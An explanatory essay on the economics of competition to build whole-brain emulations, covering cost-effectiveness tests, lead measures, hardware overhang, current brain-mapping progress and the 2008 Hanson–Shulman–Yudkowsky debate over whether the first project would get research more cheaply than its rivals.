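# Competition to develop whole-brain emulation: leads, spillovers and returns to research

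## What an emulation project makes, and when an emulation becomes cheaper than a researcher

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way to copy the workings of a particular brain into software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic steps: scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on hardware powerful enough for it to behave in essentially the same way as the original. An emulation of a chemist would know the chemistry the chemist knew. Its owner could also copy it, pause it, or run it faster than any living brain. Nobody has built a human emulation, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) places work on mouse and human brains at the proof-of-concept stage.

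Much of the argument about what would happen if somebody succeeded goes back to a November 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how quickly a machine intelligence could improve itself, and whether one small team could leave the rest of the world behind. Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller contributed guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the series. On 22 November Hanson, Shulman and Miller each published a scenario about emulations, which the posts call "bots", "ems" or "uploads". None of them doubted that cheap emulations would be enormously valuable, but they disagreed about whether the first project to make them would gain a self-reinforcing advantage or a head start that competition and leaked information would erode.

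### From a brain to a running program

The word "emulation" comes from computing. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces what the processor and memory do with each stored bit but does not simulate the electronics underneath. Brain emulation similarly aims to reproduce the internal causes of behaviour, down to some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

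To scan a brain, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image every slice. The thinnest nerve fibres measure about 50 nanometres across, and the experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap settled on a resolution of roughly 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. To interpret the images, software then has to follow each fibre from slice to slice, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals), sort the cells into types, and estimate how each part responds to its inputs. The product is a huge inventory of parts and the rules by which they affect one another. Images of dead tissue may not contain all the information needed to work out those rules, so Zanichelli and colleagues treat recording the activity of living brains as a separate capability.

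The last requirement is hardware to run the model. The computing power needed depends heavily on how much biology the model must include. Most of the workshop's experts guessed that the necessary level of detail lies between networks of fairly simple firing neurons and models that track the chemistry inside small compartments of each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that emulating a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second with the simpler model and about 10²⁵, ten million times as many, with the more detailed one. The emulation would also need a simulated body and surroundings, but these add very little computation.

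None of this requires understanding how the brain as a whole produces thought. An accurate parts list and accurate local rules would be enough, just as one can copy a machine without knowing why its designer chose each gear. But a team that copies without understanding can't tell which details it could safely leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expect that early emulations may need finer detail than later ones, and Hanson likewise assumes that the first would carry far more detail than necessary. So the first emulation is likely to be wasteful, and much of the competition would be over who can remove the unnecessary detail fastest.

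### Three milestones and a wage test

"Success" could mean three things for such a project, and they could lie years apart.

The earliest is a working emulation at any price, meaning a recognisably sane program that could hold a conversation. In a scenario from Miller's post, a group spends $300 million on a thousand hours of off-peak computing, and its emulation takes ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Each hour of thought therefore costs $3 million. No employer would pay that, but Miller's point was that somebody would, for a place in the history books.

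A cost-effective emulation is one whose hardware costs less to run than the wage of a human doing the same work, adjusted for speed. The adjustment is easy to get wrong, so here is an example with assumed prices. A researcher costs an employer $200,000 a year. An emulation of that researcher needs hardware costing $1.2 million a year. At first sight the emulation is six times too expensive. But suppose it runs at ten times human speed. It then gets through ten researcher-years of work in each calendar year, and the fair comparison is with ten salaries, or $2 million. Its cost per researcher-year is $120,000, and it passes. In general:

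yearly hardware cost ÷ speed relative to a human < yearly wage

The formula excludes the cost of the scan and the years of development because the project has already spent that money, and a second copy needs only a second set of hardware.

The formula makes the test look more exact than it is. One mind running at ten times human speed is only roughly equivalent to ten researchers. It can follow a single train of thought for the equivalent of ten years in one year, which ten people can't do, but it still has to wait for experiments that run at ordinary speed. The value of an hour's work also varies, because a faithful emulation gets tired and bored like its original. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving the emulation's state when it is sharpest, starting a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards.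 He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour or so. If he is right, an emulation that falls short by a factor of two or three in the formula could still pass the test in practice, provided the emulations accept the arrangement.

Because wages differ, emulations would become cheaper than human workers in one profession at a time. An emulation may cost less than a surgeon but more than a clerk. The first professions would be the best-paid ones for which the project has a suitable person to scan. Research and engineering pay well above the average, so emulations would probably become cheaper than humans there before they do so in most of the economy.

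Existing hardware is a long way from running an emulation for less than a researcher's pay. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) describes a model by Jianfeng Feng's team at Fudan University with as many neurons as a human brain. It took 14,012 graphics processors about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain time, or 1.7 million processor-hours per hour of brain time. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, each hour of brain time costs $3.4 million, which is coincidentally close to the figure implied by Miller's scenario and some 34,000 times the researcher's pay of about $100 an hour. The model is also much simplified, with wiring guided by an MRI scan, so it could not do anybody's job.

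Sandberg and Bostrom's projections offer a way to guess how long the gap between a working emulation and a cost-effective one would last. They extrapolated the year in which a $1 million machine could run each level of detail, then calculated that a $1 billion project could do it 11 years sooner on their faster hardware trend and 19 years sooner on the slower one. A $1 million machine that lasts five years costs $200,000 a year before electricity, about the same as the researcher in the example. So if only hardware prices improved, the richest projects could have working emulations a decade or two before anyone had cost-effective ones. Better software would shorten the gap, possibly by a lot.

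Emulations reach a further milestone when they are cheap and accepted enough to spread through the economy. Hanson expected months or years to pass while regulators approved them, sellers learned to market them and employers reorganised around them. As long as an emulation can earn more than its hardware costs to rent, someone gains by running another copy. Shulman argues that in a competitive market, copying continues until rising computing costs and falling wages leave each emulation earning just enough to pay for its hardware.

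### When the engineers are emulations

Shulman's 2008 post explains why the middle milestone matters most for the race between projects. Improving an emulation takes skilled engineers who know the project's design. Once the project can run an emulated engineer for less than a human engineer earns, it no longer has to recruit such people and spend months training them. It can run one emulation at high speed until it has mastered a new field, then copy it as many times as the hardware allows. The supply of computing hardware then limits the research, rather than the supply of experts.

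Little changes at first when the cost of running an emulation falls to that of employing a human researcher. If both cost $200,000 per researcher-year, a project with a $200 million research payroll can have 1,000 humans or 1,000 emulations, and saves nothing by switching. Before that point, even a fivefold cut in the running cost, from $2 million per researcher-year to $400,000, would not enlarge the research staff, because humans would still be cheaper. After it, every cut lets the project run more emulated researchers, who can work on improving the technology further. At $120,000 per researcher-year the same payroll supports about 1,670 of them, and at $20,000 it supports 10,000.

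This assumes that the project has somebody suitable to emulate. The synapse-level mapping that Zanichelli and colleagues describe destroys the brain and takes place after death, so a project could not use it to copy its best engineers while they were alive. The first emulations might be of people who knew nothing about the design. They would have to learn it, though at ten or a hundred times human speed the delay may be short.

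### Measuring a lead

A project's time lead and its capability ratio are different measures, though people often treat them as interchangeable. The time lead is how long after the project a rival reaches the same result. The capability ratio is the project's efficiency or output divided by the rival's at the same moment. On 16 November 2008, Hanson listed reasons why the best firm in a market might be much better, or only slightly better, than the second best, which is close to asking about the capability ratio.

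Suppose a leader reaches cost-effectiveness when $1 million a year of hardware runs five emulated researchers, and a rival follows the same path one year later. The table shows how many emulated researchers each can run per $1 million of hardware, first if the leader's improvements slow down and then if they speed up. The figures are invented.

| Years after the leader reaches cost-effectiveness | Slowing: leader | Slowing: rival | Ratio | Accelerating: leader | Accelerating: rival | Ratio |
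|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 150 | 50 | 3 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 | 2 | 320 | 40 | 8 |

The time lead is one year throughout. Yet the ratio falls from 10 to 2 in one case and rises from 2 to 8 in the other. The reason is that, when a rival repeats the leader's path, the ratio at any moment equals the factor by which the leader has improved over the length of its lead. A year's lead is worth whatever the leader achieved in the past year. (The absolute gap tells yet another story: in the slowing case it widens from 45 researchers to 150 while the ratio shrinks.)

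Which column is closer to the truth depends partly on research returns, meaning the improvement in emulation cost or quality that a project gains from one more unit of research spending or labour. Returns can fall when measured by labour but rise when measured by spending. Suppose 100 researcher-years of emulated work cut the running cost from $120,000 to $60,000 per researcher-year, and the next 100 cut it only to $40,000. Measured by labour, returns have fallen, from a 50% saving to a 33% saving. But the first batch of work cost $12 million and the second $6 million, so the percentage saving per dollar has risen.

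The table also assumes that the rival stays exactly one year behind. Whether it does depends partly on spillover, which is knowledge produced by one project that lowers another's research cost without full payment. A licence sold at its full value doesn't count. The leader may publish the knowledge, rivals may work it out from the product, departing staff may take it with them, or somebody may steal it. If the leader spends a year discovering that an emulation stays sane without some piece of cell chemistry that takes a lot of computing to simulate, a rival who hears of it can skip most of that year. Hanson lists such "info leaks" among the things that narrow the gap between competitors, because the more they learn about each other's efforts, the more they copy the best one.

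A project's lead can depend on the milestone used to measure it. Hanson thought that the first team to produce a high-fidelity emulation might not be the first to sell one, and that the first to bring the cost low enough to sell emulations might not be the first to reach a much lower cost. A project that is a year ahead when its emulation first speaks could be a year behind by the time emulations are profitable.

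## How far ahead the first successful project would be

Hanson guessed that the first successful project would be about a year ahead. He reached this estimate by telling a story about investors in his post of 22 November 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint.

In Hanson's story, exclusive rights to an emulation that costs less than most human wages are worth many trillions of dollars, so society might do well to pay a trillion dollars for a 1% chance of success. Nobody would, because investors could keep only a small share of the benefit, and because people who control that much money hear too many crazy claims from clever-looking people to believe this one. Once a 1% chance cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, since few investors tolerate losses for longer, and others would learn from their failures what not to try. Eventually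 one project would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. News of it would draw enormous investment, even if the emulation was very expensive to run. Rivals using very different methods might have to retool before they could copy the winner, but Hanson couldn't imagine that many different methods. He therefore found it hard to see how the leader could be "much more than a year ahead".

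He gives no calculation for the one-year figure, and the large number of entrants supports it less than it seems to. If fifty projects each have an independent 1% chance of success, at least one succeeds about 39% of the time, but two or more succeed only about 9% of the time. So in more than three-quarters of the cases with a winner, no other project succeeds. If several projects would instead finish at random times spread over a decade, the average gap between first and second is ten years divided by one more than the number of finishers. That gap is one year with nine finishers and two and a half years with three.

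Real projects would not be independent. Better microscopes, cheaper chips and new neuroscience raise everybody's chances together, and a success gives the others something to copy. Hanson's year therefore depends mostly on what happens after the first success becomes known. In his 16 November list of what separates the best competitor from the rest, Hanson notes that more competitors bring the second-best closer to the best, but that results spread out when competitors work for a long time before anyone scores them, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. A brain emulation project might work for ten years before it has anything to show, which could widen the gap between first and second.

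The lessons from failed projects may also be less useful than Hanson assumed. Outsiders would need to know why a project failed, and a team that scanned at too coarse a resolution can look much like one that ran out of money a year before it would have succeeded.

A first success would attract a rush of investment. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting neighbouring fields. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, adds that the work relies on lab skills that take years or decades to acquire, and that chemistry and physics limit the speed of many steps. If that success came tomorrow, much of the new money would go into bidding for the same few hundred people. Latecomers would fare better in Hanson's scenario, because dozens of billion-dollar projects would have trained a much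 larger workforce by then.

### How many approaches there are

Hanson was right that there aren't many broadly different approaches to whole-brain emulation. Everyone plans to preserve a brain, image it, trace its wiring and fit a model to the result. The plans differ in how they would carry out those steps.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe three ways to image synapses. Electron microscopy produced nearly all the existing wiring maps, but its images reveal little about the molecules in the tissue. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a polymer until a light microscope can resolve synapses, and lets researchers label particular proteins. X-ray microscopy can handle much thicker slices, which makes reconstruction simpler, but it is less mature. Researchers have also taken different approaches to proofreading, which means finding the places where tracing software has cut one neuron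 in two or fused two into one. Google Research trained a program called PATHFINDER on thousands of human-checked neurons to recognise what a plausible neuron looks like, and Schons reports that it cuts the human work about 80-fold. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, instead labels the tissue itself, giving each neuron its own combination of proteins so that it shows up in a distinct colour.

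If the first successful emulation depended on chemistry that electron microscopes don't show, a rival with an electron-microscope scan could need years to catch up. It could replace its tracing software fairly quickly, but adding protein labels to a brain it had already sliced and imaged without them would be much harder, so it would need another brain and different machines. Schons thinks the newest methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years, and a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons.

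Neuroscientists disagree about the point that would force such a restart. In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 of them for *What are memories made of?* (2025). About 70% agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, rather than in molecular details. But a majority also thought that reading a memory from a static brain would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Well-informed projects could therefore easily make different choices about what to scan.

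So the premise looks weak as a claim about the typical rival. But the size of the lead depends on the nearest rival, and a close rival is more likely when there are more projects. If 36 projects were spread evenly over three imaging methods, eleven others would share the winner's method and could skip the retooling, while with only four projects, perhaps none would. A lead of a year or so seems reasonable if Hanson's dozens of projects exist. If only a handful do, the leader could be several years ahead because no other project has bought the right microscopes.

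### Miller's expensive first emulation

The first emulation in Miller's scenario, at $3 million per hour of thought, would give rivals a great deal of notice. His group starts as soon as its $300 million is enough to run an emulation at all. It rents a thousand hours of off-peak computing, which he thought would be long enough to prove the point, on hardware worth about $3 billion by his rough figures.

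Renting gives the group ten times as much hardware as buying would. If the price of computing halves every two years, it can act six or seven years sooner than a buyer with the same budget. But the cost of its emulation has to fall by a factor of 30,000 to match that of a human researcher, which would take about fifteen halvings, or thirty years, through cheaper hardware alone. Better software would shorten the wait. Hanson expected projects to find several orders of magnitude of savings easily once they had a working emulation to simplify. A thousandfold saving would leave a factor of 30, which cheaper hardware would cover in about ten years.

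During those years rivals would know that emulation works, and they could estimate fairly well when it would become profitable. Miller expected governments to spend trillions of dollars on crash programmes. Hanson replied in a comment that there need not be a "race" to "win". Miller may well have overstated how much governments would spend, but even a small fraction of his figure would be far more than the pioneer's $300 million, so the group that ran the first emulation would have little reason to expect to run the first profitable one.

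The warning depends on the pioneers publicizing their work. Miller's pioneers would do so because they want a place in the history books. A military project might not, though Hanson thought information about progress would leak anyway. The scenario also assumes that a good scan and a good model will exist while computing is still very expensive, but computing may become cheap first.

### Which requirement comes last

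A project needs a scan, hardware, and a model that can turn the scan into behaviour. Unless all three arrive together, the last to arrive largely determines what the first success looks like and how close the rivals are.

If hardware is the last obstacle, several projects will have usable scans and models and will be waiting for computing to get cheap enough. The project willing to pay the most will then run the first emulation. If prices halve every two years, a rival with 70% of the leader's budget gets there a year later, and a rival with half the budget gets there two years later. A rival that raises more money on the news can catch up as soon as it pays for and books the machines. Hanson's figure of a year looks safest in this case, because costs fall gradually and no project suddenly has thousands of emulated researchers.

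Sandberg (2010), *Why early singularities are softer*, made a similar argument about artificial intelligence in general, summarising a talk he had given with Shulman. The conference paper from that talk, Shulman and Sandberg (2010), *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, starts from the common argument that computing power beyond that of a human brain will become cheap within decades, that the software for human-level AI will probably follow within two more decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Sandberg doubted that software follows so readily. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. He suggested that some research is serial because it needs rare insights, and experiments whose results have to come in before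 the next one can start, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 working for ten.

If the software comes early, the first human-level system will need about the biggest computer its developers can afford. They will have little capacity left to run copies, and the supply of new hardware will limit growth. If the software comes late, hardware will have improved enough for the developers to run many copies, or very fast ones, straight away. Sandberg called this surplus computing power a hardware overhang and concluded that an early transition should be gentler than a late one.

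He regarded emulation as limited mostly by hardware, and so as a possible route to the gentler kind of transition. But he added that emulation projects could get stuck on the neuroscience, and then the overhang would apply to them too. The table gives rough figures for that case. It assumes that a $1 billion machine can run one emulation at human speed and lasts five years, and that prices halve every two years, which is close to the slower of the two hardware trends in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap.

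| Wait for the last missing piece after a $1 billion machine would have been enough | Price of a machine for one emulation | Hardware cost per year | Emulations on $1 billion of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $200 million | 1 |
| 10 years | $31 million | $6 million | 32 |
| 20 years | $1 million | $200,000 | about 1,000 |
| 30 years | $31,000 | $6,000 | about 33,000 |

After a twenty-year wait, the first emulation costs about as much as a human researcher on the day it works. This removes Miller's long, expensive middle period and the warning it would have given. Rivals have the same cheap hardware, so each can also run a thousand emulations once it has its own model. But a rival two years behind on a series of experiments, each dependent on the last, can't catch up simply by hiring twice as many people. In this case the lead is the time a rival needs to redo the modelling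 work or learn its results, and there's no obvious reason for that to be one year.

An overhang occurs whenever hardware isn't the last technology to be ready, so there would also be one if scanning came last. The race would be quite different, though, because scanning would need a large plant. Schons describes a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which estimated that imaging one mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. If the work scales with the number of neurons, imaging a human brain in five years by the same method would take about 24,000 microscopes. Newer methods should need far fewer, but a project near that scale would still have to place big orders with a small industry, put up buildings and hire technicians, so rivals could watch its progress and guess when it would finish.

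Only a few governments and companies could afford to compete. Extrapolating from mouse brains, Schons estimates that the first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions, assuming software takes over the proofreading. A group couldn't get a 1% chance of a complete scan by scanning 1% of a brain, so scanning doesn't fit Hanson's scenario, in which dozens of groups each pay under $1 billion for a 1% chance of success.

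Those few rivals could at least make up lost time fairly easily by buying more microscopes, since many can work on one brain at once. If the leader needs four years to image a brain, a rival that starts two years later with twice as many microscopes would finish at about the same time. But the rival would have to pay for an entire plant, while the leader could already be scanning a second person at the lower price.

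### Where the field stands

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress on five animals, counting humans, in 2025. The table combines their figures with neuron counts from Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring maps that show synapses | Recording of individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete | about half of all neurons |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for a female brain and a male central nervous system | tens of thousands of neurons |
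| Larval zebrafish | under a million | whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | about 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | about a million neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | very small clinical samples |

The human sample is less than a millionth of the brain, and proofreaders had finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Working models lag behind the maps. In 2024, a group at Berkeley built a model from the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain. When they fed it simulated sugar signals, its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But most of the virtual brain was inactive, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate. The worm's wiring has been mapped since 1986, and models of the worm reproduce some basic behaviours.

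Brain mapping is quickly getting cheaper. The cost per neuron was about $16,500 for the first worm map and about $100 for recent projects on small animals. Mouse neurons are larger and more tangled, and proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for each. Schons calculates that to map a whole brain for about $1 billion, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Current costs are far above those targets, but Zanichelli and colleagues see no basic physical obstacle. Dead tissue can be stored, so a team can take as long as it needs to image it.

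The best optical methods for recording a living brain follow about a million mouse neurons some 20 times a second, or 20 million readings per second. Following every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take about 17 trillion readings per second, 860,000 times as many. Schons puts the improvement over the past forty years at about a thousandfold. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, because living tissue imposes limits that dead tissue does not.

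Researchers hope to use small animals, in which they can measure both the activity and the structure of neurons, to learn how to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry. They could then apply what they learn to a scan of a human brain. Teams from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google Research have recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish and then imaged the same fish's brain. The work has cost over $10 million since 2019. Nobody yet knows how to infer function reliably from structure, even in animals this small.

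On this evidence, modelling is the requirement most likely to be met last, and scanning is almost as likely. Schons says the main difficulty today is getting the data to set a model's parameters, not raw computing speed. He estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest kind of neuron would need about 20,000 graphics processors, few enough to fit in a large data centre, and that they would spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

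The size of the overhang depends on how far computing prices fall before the first emulation. At the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier, those 20,000 processors cost $40,000 an hour, or 400 times a researcher's pay, even if they can run the emulation in real time. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. If prices halve every two years, the same computing would cost about $20 an hour by 2048. An emulation that worked with such simple neurons would then be cheaper than a researcher as soon as it existed.

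That leaves only a fivefold margin. If neurons need a model that takes a hundred times as much computing, the first emulation costs $2,000 an hour in 2048 and hardware is the last requirement to be met. On Sandberg and Bostrom's faster trend the margin grows to about 2,500-fold, but that is still far smaller than the ten-million-fold gap between the two levels of biological detail that most of their workshop's experts thought plausible. The current evidence favours an overhang, but only weakly, because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs.

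Even with an overhang, rivals might get some warning, because the modelling rules would have to work in animals before anyone would spend billions on emulating a person. Schons expects the first good emulation of an insect or fish brain within three to eight years, and a convincing mouse emulation for about a billion dollars in the 2030s. Investors could learn from a working mouse emulation which methods to back, so it would partly serve the same purpose as Miller's $3-million-an-hour human emulation. Schons also expects the first human models to combine data from many brains, so they wouldn't reproduce any particular person. A generic emulation like this couldn't replace a chemist because it would have no knowledge of chemistry. A project would still need to scan a suitable person in detail, which would give rivals time to respond.

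No project currently has much of a lead. Schons describes a few hundred researchers in scattered academic labs. The main mapping efforts include the zebrafish teams, E11 Bio and a programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023. That programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033. Some of the X-ray work takes place at synchrotrons, large accelerators that produce intense X-rays. None of these groups has close to the capacity needed for a human brain. Schons outlines a "Brain Fab" that would bring imaging, recording and computing together on one site, and whoever first built something like it would have a real head start in scanning.

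### When emulations might arrive

Schons gives wide margins for his estimates. Costs could be ten times higher, a mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and a human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. All of these estimates depend on first emulating a small brain successfully.

The neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed were much more pessimistic. Their median estimates were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. Their median probability that a preserved brain's structure contains enough information for an emulation was only about 40%. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, so the medians may not represent the profession. Still, the two forecasts for humans are more than 75 years apart, and the neuroscientists' date even for the worm is later than the one Schons gives for a fly or a fish.

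In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people who work on AI, forecasting, philosophy and the study of digital minds what kind of computer system would first have subjective experience. The median estimates were 50% for machine-learning systems and 15% for brain simulations, of animals or humans. The question wasn't about when emulations would arrive, and a simulation could be the first system with subjective experience without being able to do anyone's job. But some participants thought emulations would arrive only after human-level AI, if at all, and that AI might speed up their development. Schons doubts that the speed-up would be dramatic, because so much of the work is handling tissue. If those participants are right about the order, rivals without emulations might have cheap AI researchers instead, and a lead in emulation would be worth less.

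The later the first emulation arrives, the less likely it is that hardware will be the last requirement met. Computing prices can't be relied on to halve every two years until 2125, but ten more halvings after the late 2040s would cut them another thousandfold. If the neuroscientists are closer to the truth than Schons, the first working emulation would probably be cheap from the start, unless it needs close to the most detailed biology on Sandberg and Bostrom's range. Projects behind the leader would then not get the decade or more of notice that an expensive first emulation would give them in Miller's scenario.

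## Whether the leader gets research more cheaply than its rivals

Suppose only one project has cost-effective emulations. If its money buys more research than its rivals' money does, its lead could grow even when they all spend the same amount. Shulman and Yudkowsky argued that its money would buy a great deal more, while Hanson thought they were making an elementary mistake about costs. None of them gave figures in the exchange, which took place in the comments under Shulman's post of 22 November 2008 and is reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky. Figures make it easier to see when each side is right.

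### The case for cheaper research

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), Shulman argues that the leader gets more research per dollar than its rivals because it can copy emulated engineers, while they still have to hire, train and pay people. A billion-dollar project might employ thousands of researchers, some much better than others, whereas the leader can copy whichever of its emulated engineers is best.

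Shulman also gave a reason to think these engineers would still have improvements to find. He argued that a few thousand humans must have been making good progress just beforehand, because their progress had brought the cost of running an emulation below a human wage. This doesn't follow if cheaper computing accounted for most of that fall, since the researchers could then have been stuck for years.

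Shulman wrote in 2010 that emulations could substitute for humans in almost any cognitive task, but somebody still has to do laboratory work such as slicing and staining tissue. Emulations can replace human researchers most fully in research on making existing emulations cheaper, because that is mostly computer work. Engineers take some detail out of the model, run it, and check that the emulated person is still sane.

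Yudkowsky argued that the developer that starts with the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research, because it gets its emulations "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage grows over time.

Suppose an emulated engineer-year costs the leader $20,000 in hardware, and the going rate for an engineer-year, human or emulated, is $150,000. If the leader and a rival each have $15 million to spend on research, the rival can hire 100 engineer-years, while the leader can apparently run 750.

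### Hanson's objection

Hanson first replied that selling a product for more than it costs to make brings in profit, and profit is only wealth. The leader can invest its wealth in research, but so can anyone else with money. An advantage at making emulations therefore doesn't give the leader an advantage at finding cheaper ways to make them, just as owning a profitable oil well doesn't make someone better at inventing drills.

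Yudkowsky answered that the leader would use the emulations as its researchers. Hanson told him to review opportunity cost, and later explained that the cost of using any product is the revenue you would get by selling or renting it to others. If a customer would pay $150,000 for an emulated engineer, using that engineer in its own lab costs the leader $150,000, even if the hardware costs little. Hanson added that if firms gained much by buying their own products at wholesale prices, they would join large cooperatives to do it. He said that in practice conglomerates suffer from clumsy internal pricing and usually do better as separate firms.

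The principle is standard economics. A firm does best when it values goods that one division supplies to another at the cost of one more unit, including any outside income it gives up. *Internal Pricing* (Baldenius 2009), a survey of how firms value such goods, traces the principle to a 1956 study by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. But the remark about cooperatives doesn't apply well to this case. Baldenius explains that firms often make specialised inputs themselves because an outside supplier would charge a monopoly price or because dealing with one could leak proprietary technology. Rivals of an emulation project would face that sort of supplier, and they couldn't get emulations at cost by forming a cooperative unless the leader joined it.

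Shulman replied that he understood the economics and was talking about the first project to have cost-effective emulations, at a time when nobody else knew how to make them. That project can turn cash into better emulations by renting hardware and running its own emulated engineers on it, whereas its rivals can only hire people. He said that being the only one to know the design would give the project a far higher return on research spending than anyone else got. He didn't address the sales that the leader gives up, but it may not have to give up any if it can always rent more hardware.

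### What an in-house engineer really costs

Suppose first that the leader has enough hardware for 750 emulations and can't get more, and that customers would take all 750 at $150,000 each. It pays the $15 million hardware bill whatever the emulations do. It gives up a $150,000 sale for each engineer it keeps for research, so 100 of them cost it $15 million, the same as the rival pays for 100. Hanson is right about this situation. The leader could make a profit of $97.5 million a year by selling everything, so it is much richer than the rival, but it gets no more research per dollar than the rival does.

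Even then, research costs the leader and its rivals the same only if the leader can sell more emulations without lowering its price. Baldenius and Reichelstein (2006), in *External and Internal Pricing in Multidivisional Firms*, modelled a firm that both uses and sells a component nobody else makes. When capacity is fixed, using one more unit inside the firm costs it the revenue that unit would have added outside. That is less than the price, because the firm has to cut the price to every customer to sell one more. If a 1% price cut raises the leader's sales by 3%, another emulation sold at $150,000 adds only $100,000 to revenue. The leader then gets 150 engineer-years for each $15 million it gives up. The difference would probably be smaller at first, because a few hundred emulations would hardly affect the going rate for engineers.

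Now suppose the leader can rent as much hardware as it likes for $20,000 per emulation. It can serve all the customers it wants and then rent more machines for the lab, so an in-house engineer displaces no sale and costs only $20,000. At that cost, $15 million buys 750 engineer-years, against the rival's 100. The leader wouldn't gain by selling those extra emulations instead, because a monopolist stops selling when one more sale would lose it more, by lowering the price of all the others, than the sale brings in. Baldenius and Reichelstein get the same result for a firm with ample capacity, which should charge outsiders the monopoly price and its own divisions only the cost of production. Each emulation that the leader rents out also helps to finance the lab, since it earns $130,000 after hardware, enough to run another six and a half engineers.

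If rivals then learn the design, they can rent the same hardware and run the same emulations. As they compete for customers, the price falls towards $20,000 and the leader loses its advantage.

| Price of an engineer-year | Rival gets for $15 million | Leader gets for $15 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 100 | 750 | 7.5 |
| $60,000 | 250 | 750 | 3 |
| $40,000 | 375 | 750 | 2 |
| $20,000 | 750 | 750 | 1 |

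When hardware is scarce, the price of an emulation may not fall much. Instead, the projects will bid up hardware rents until an emulation earns barely more than it costs to run, and the leader will again pay as much for research as its rivals.

The example suggests that the leader's research advantage is the difference between what rivals pay for an engineer-year and what it costs the leader to use one, including the lost sale, though neither Hanson nor Shulman puts it this way. If hardware is fixed and customers are plentiful, the leader could have sold each engineer-year it uses, so its cost rises to the market price and the advantage disappears. The advantage also disappears when rivals copy the design, because competition lowers the price to the cost. It lasts while only the leader knows the design and can still get more hardware cheaply.

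That probably describes the period just after the leader reaches cost-effectiveness. The leader would be competing for hardware with people running ordinary software, who wouldn't pay $150,000 for machines worth $20,000 to them. It could therefore rent at roughly the ordinary price until it was using a noticeable share of the world's supply. So Shulman's argument is stronger at first. But he also expected a government-backed leader to run "many millions of copies". At that scale hardware would become expensive or run out, and Hanson's accounting would apply again. A government might commandeer the machines, but it would give up whatever else they could have done.

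If emulations become cost-effective because hardware prices fall gradually, there is no gap at first. With prices halving every two years, hardware alone would take about six years to bring the annual cost of running an emulation from $150,000 down to $20,000. If the emulation arrives after a long hardware overhang, the gap is there from the start. In the earlier example of a thirty-year wait, running an emulation costs $6,000 a year, one twenty-fifth of what the engineer costs.

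A large company could also waste its advantage by setting its internal prices too high. Baldenius and Reichelstein cite surveys in which 30% to 45% of firms based their internal prices on the market price, and another in which internal buyers got discounts of 5% to 40%. In the example with plentiful hardware, the right discount is 87%. A lab that got only 40% off would pay $90,000 per engineer-year and could afford 167 engineer-years rather than 750. A small project with a single budget faces less of this risk.

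Engineers aren't the whole research budget, either. Kaj Sotala, in a summary of the debate reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, compares the problem to Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a program speeds up when only part of it can run in parallel. Here, if engineers make up a share *f* of the cost of a research programme, and the leader gets them *n* times more cheaply, it gets this many times as much research per dollar:

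1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

If engineers make up 90% of rivals' research costs, a leader whose engineers are 7.5 times cheaper gets 4.5 times as much research per dollar. If they make up half, it gets only 1.8 times as much, and even free engineers would only double its research per dollar. Much of the remaining cost would be hardware for running test emulations. The leader might save there too, because its emulations need less hardware for each test.

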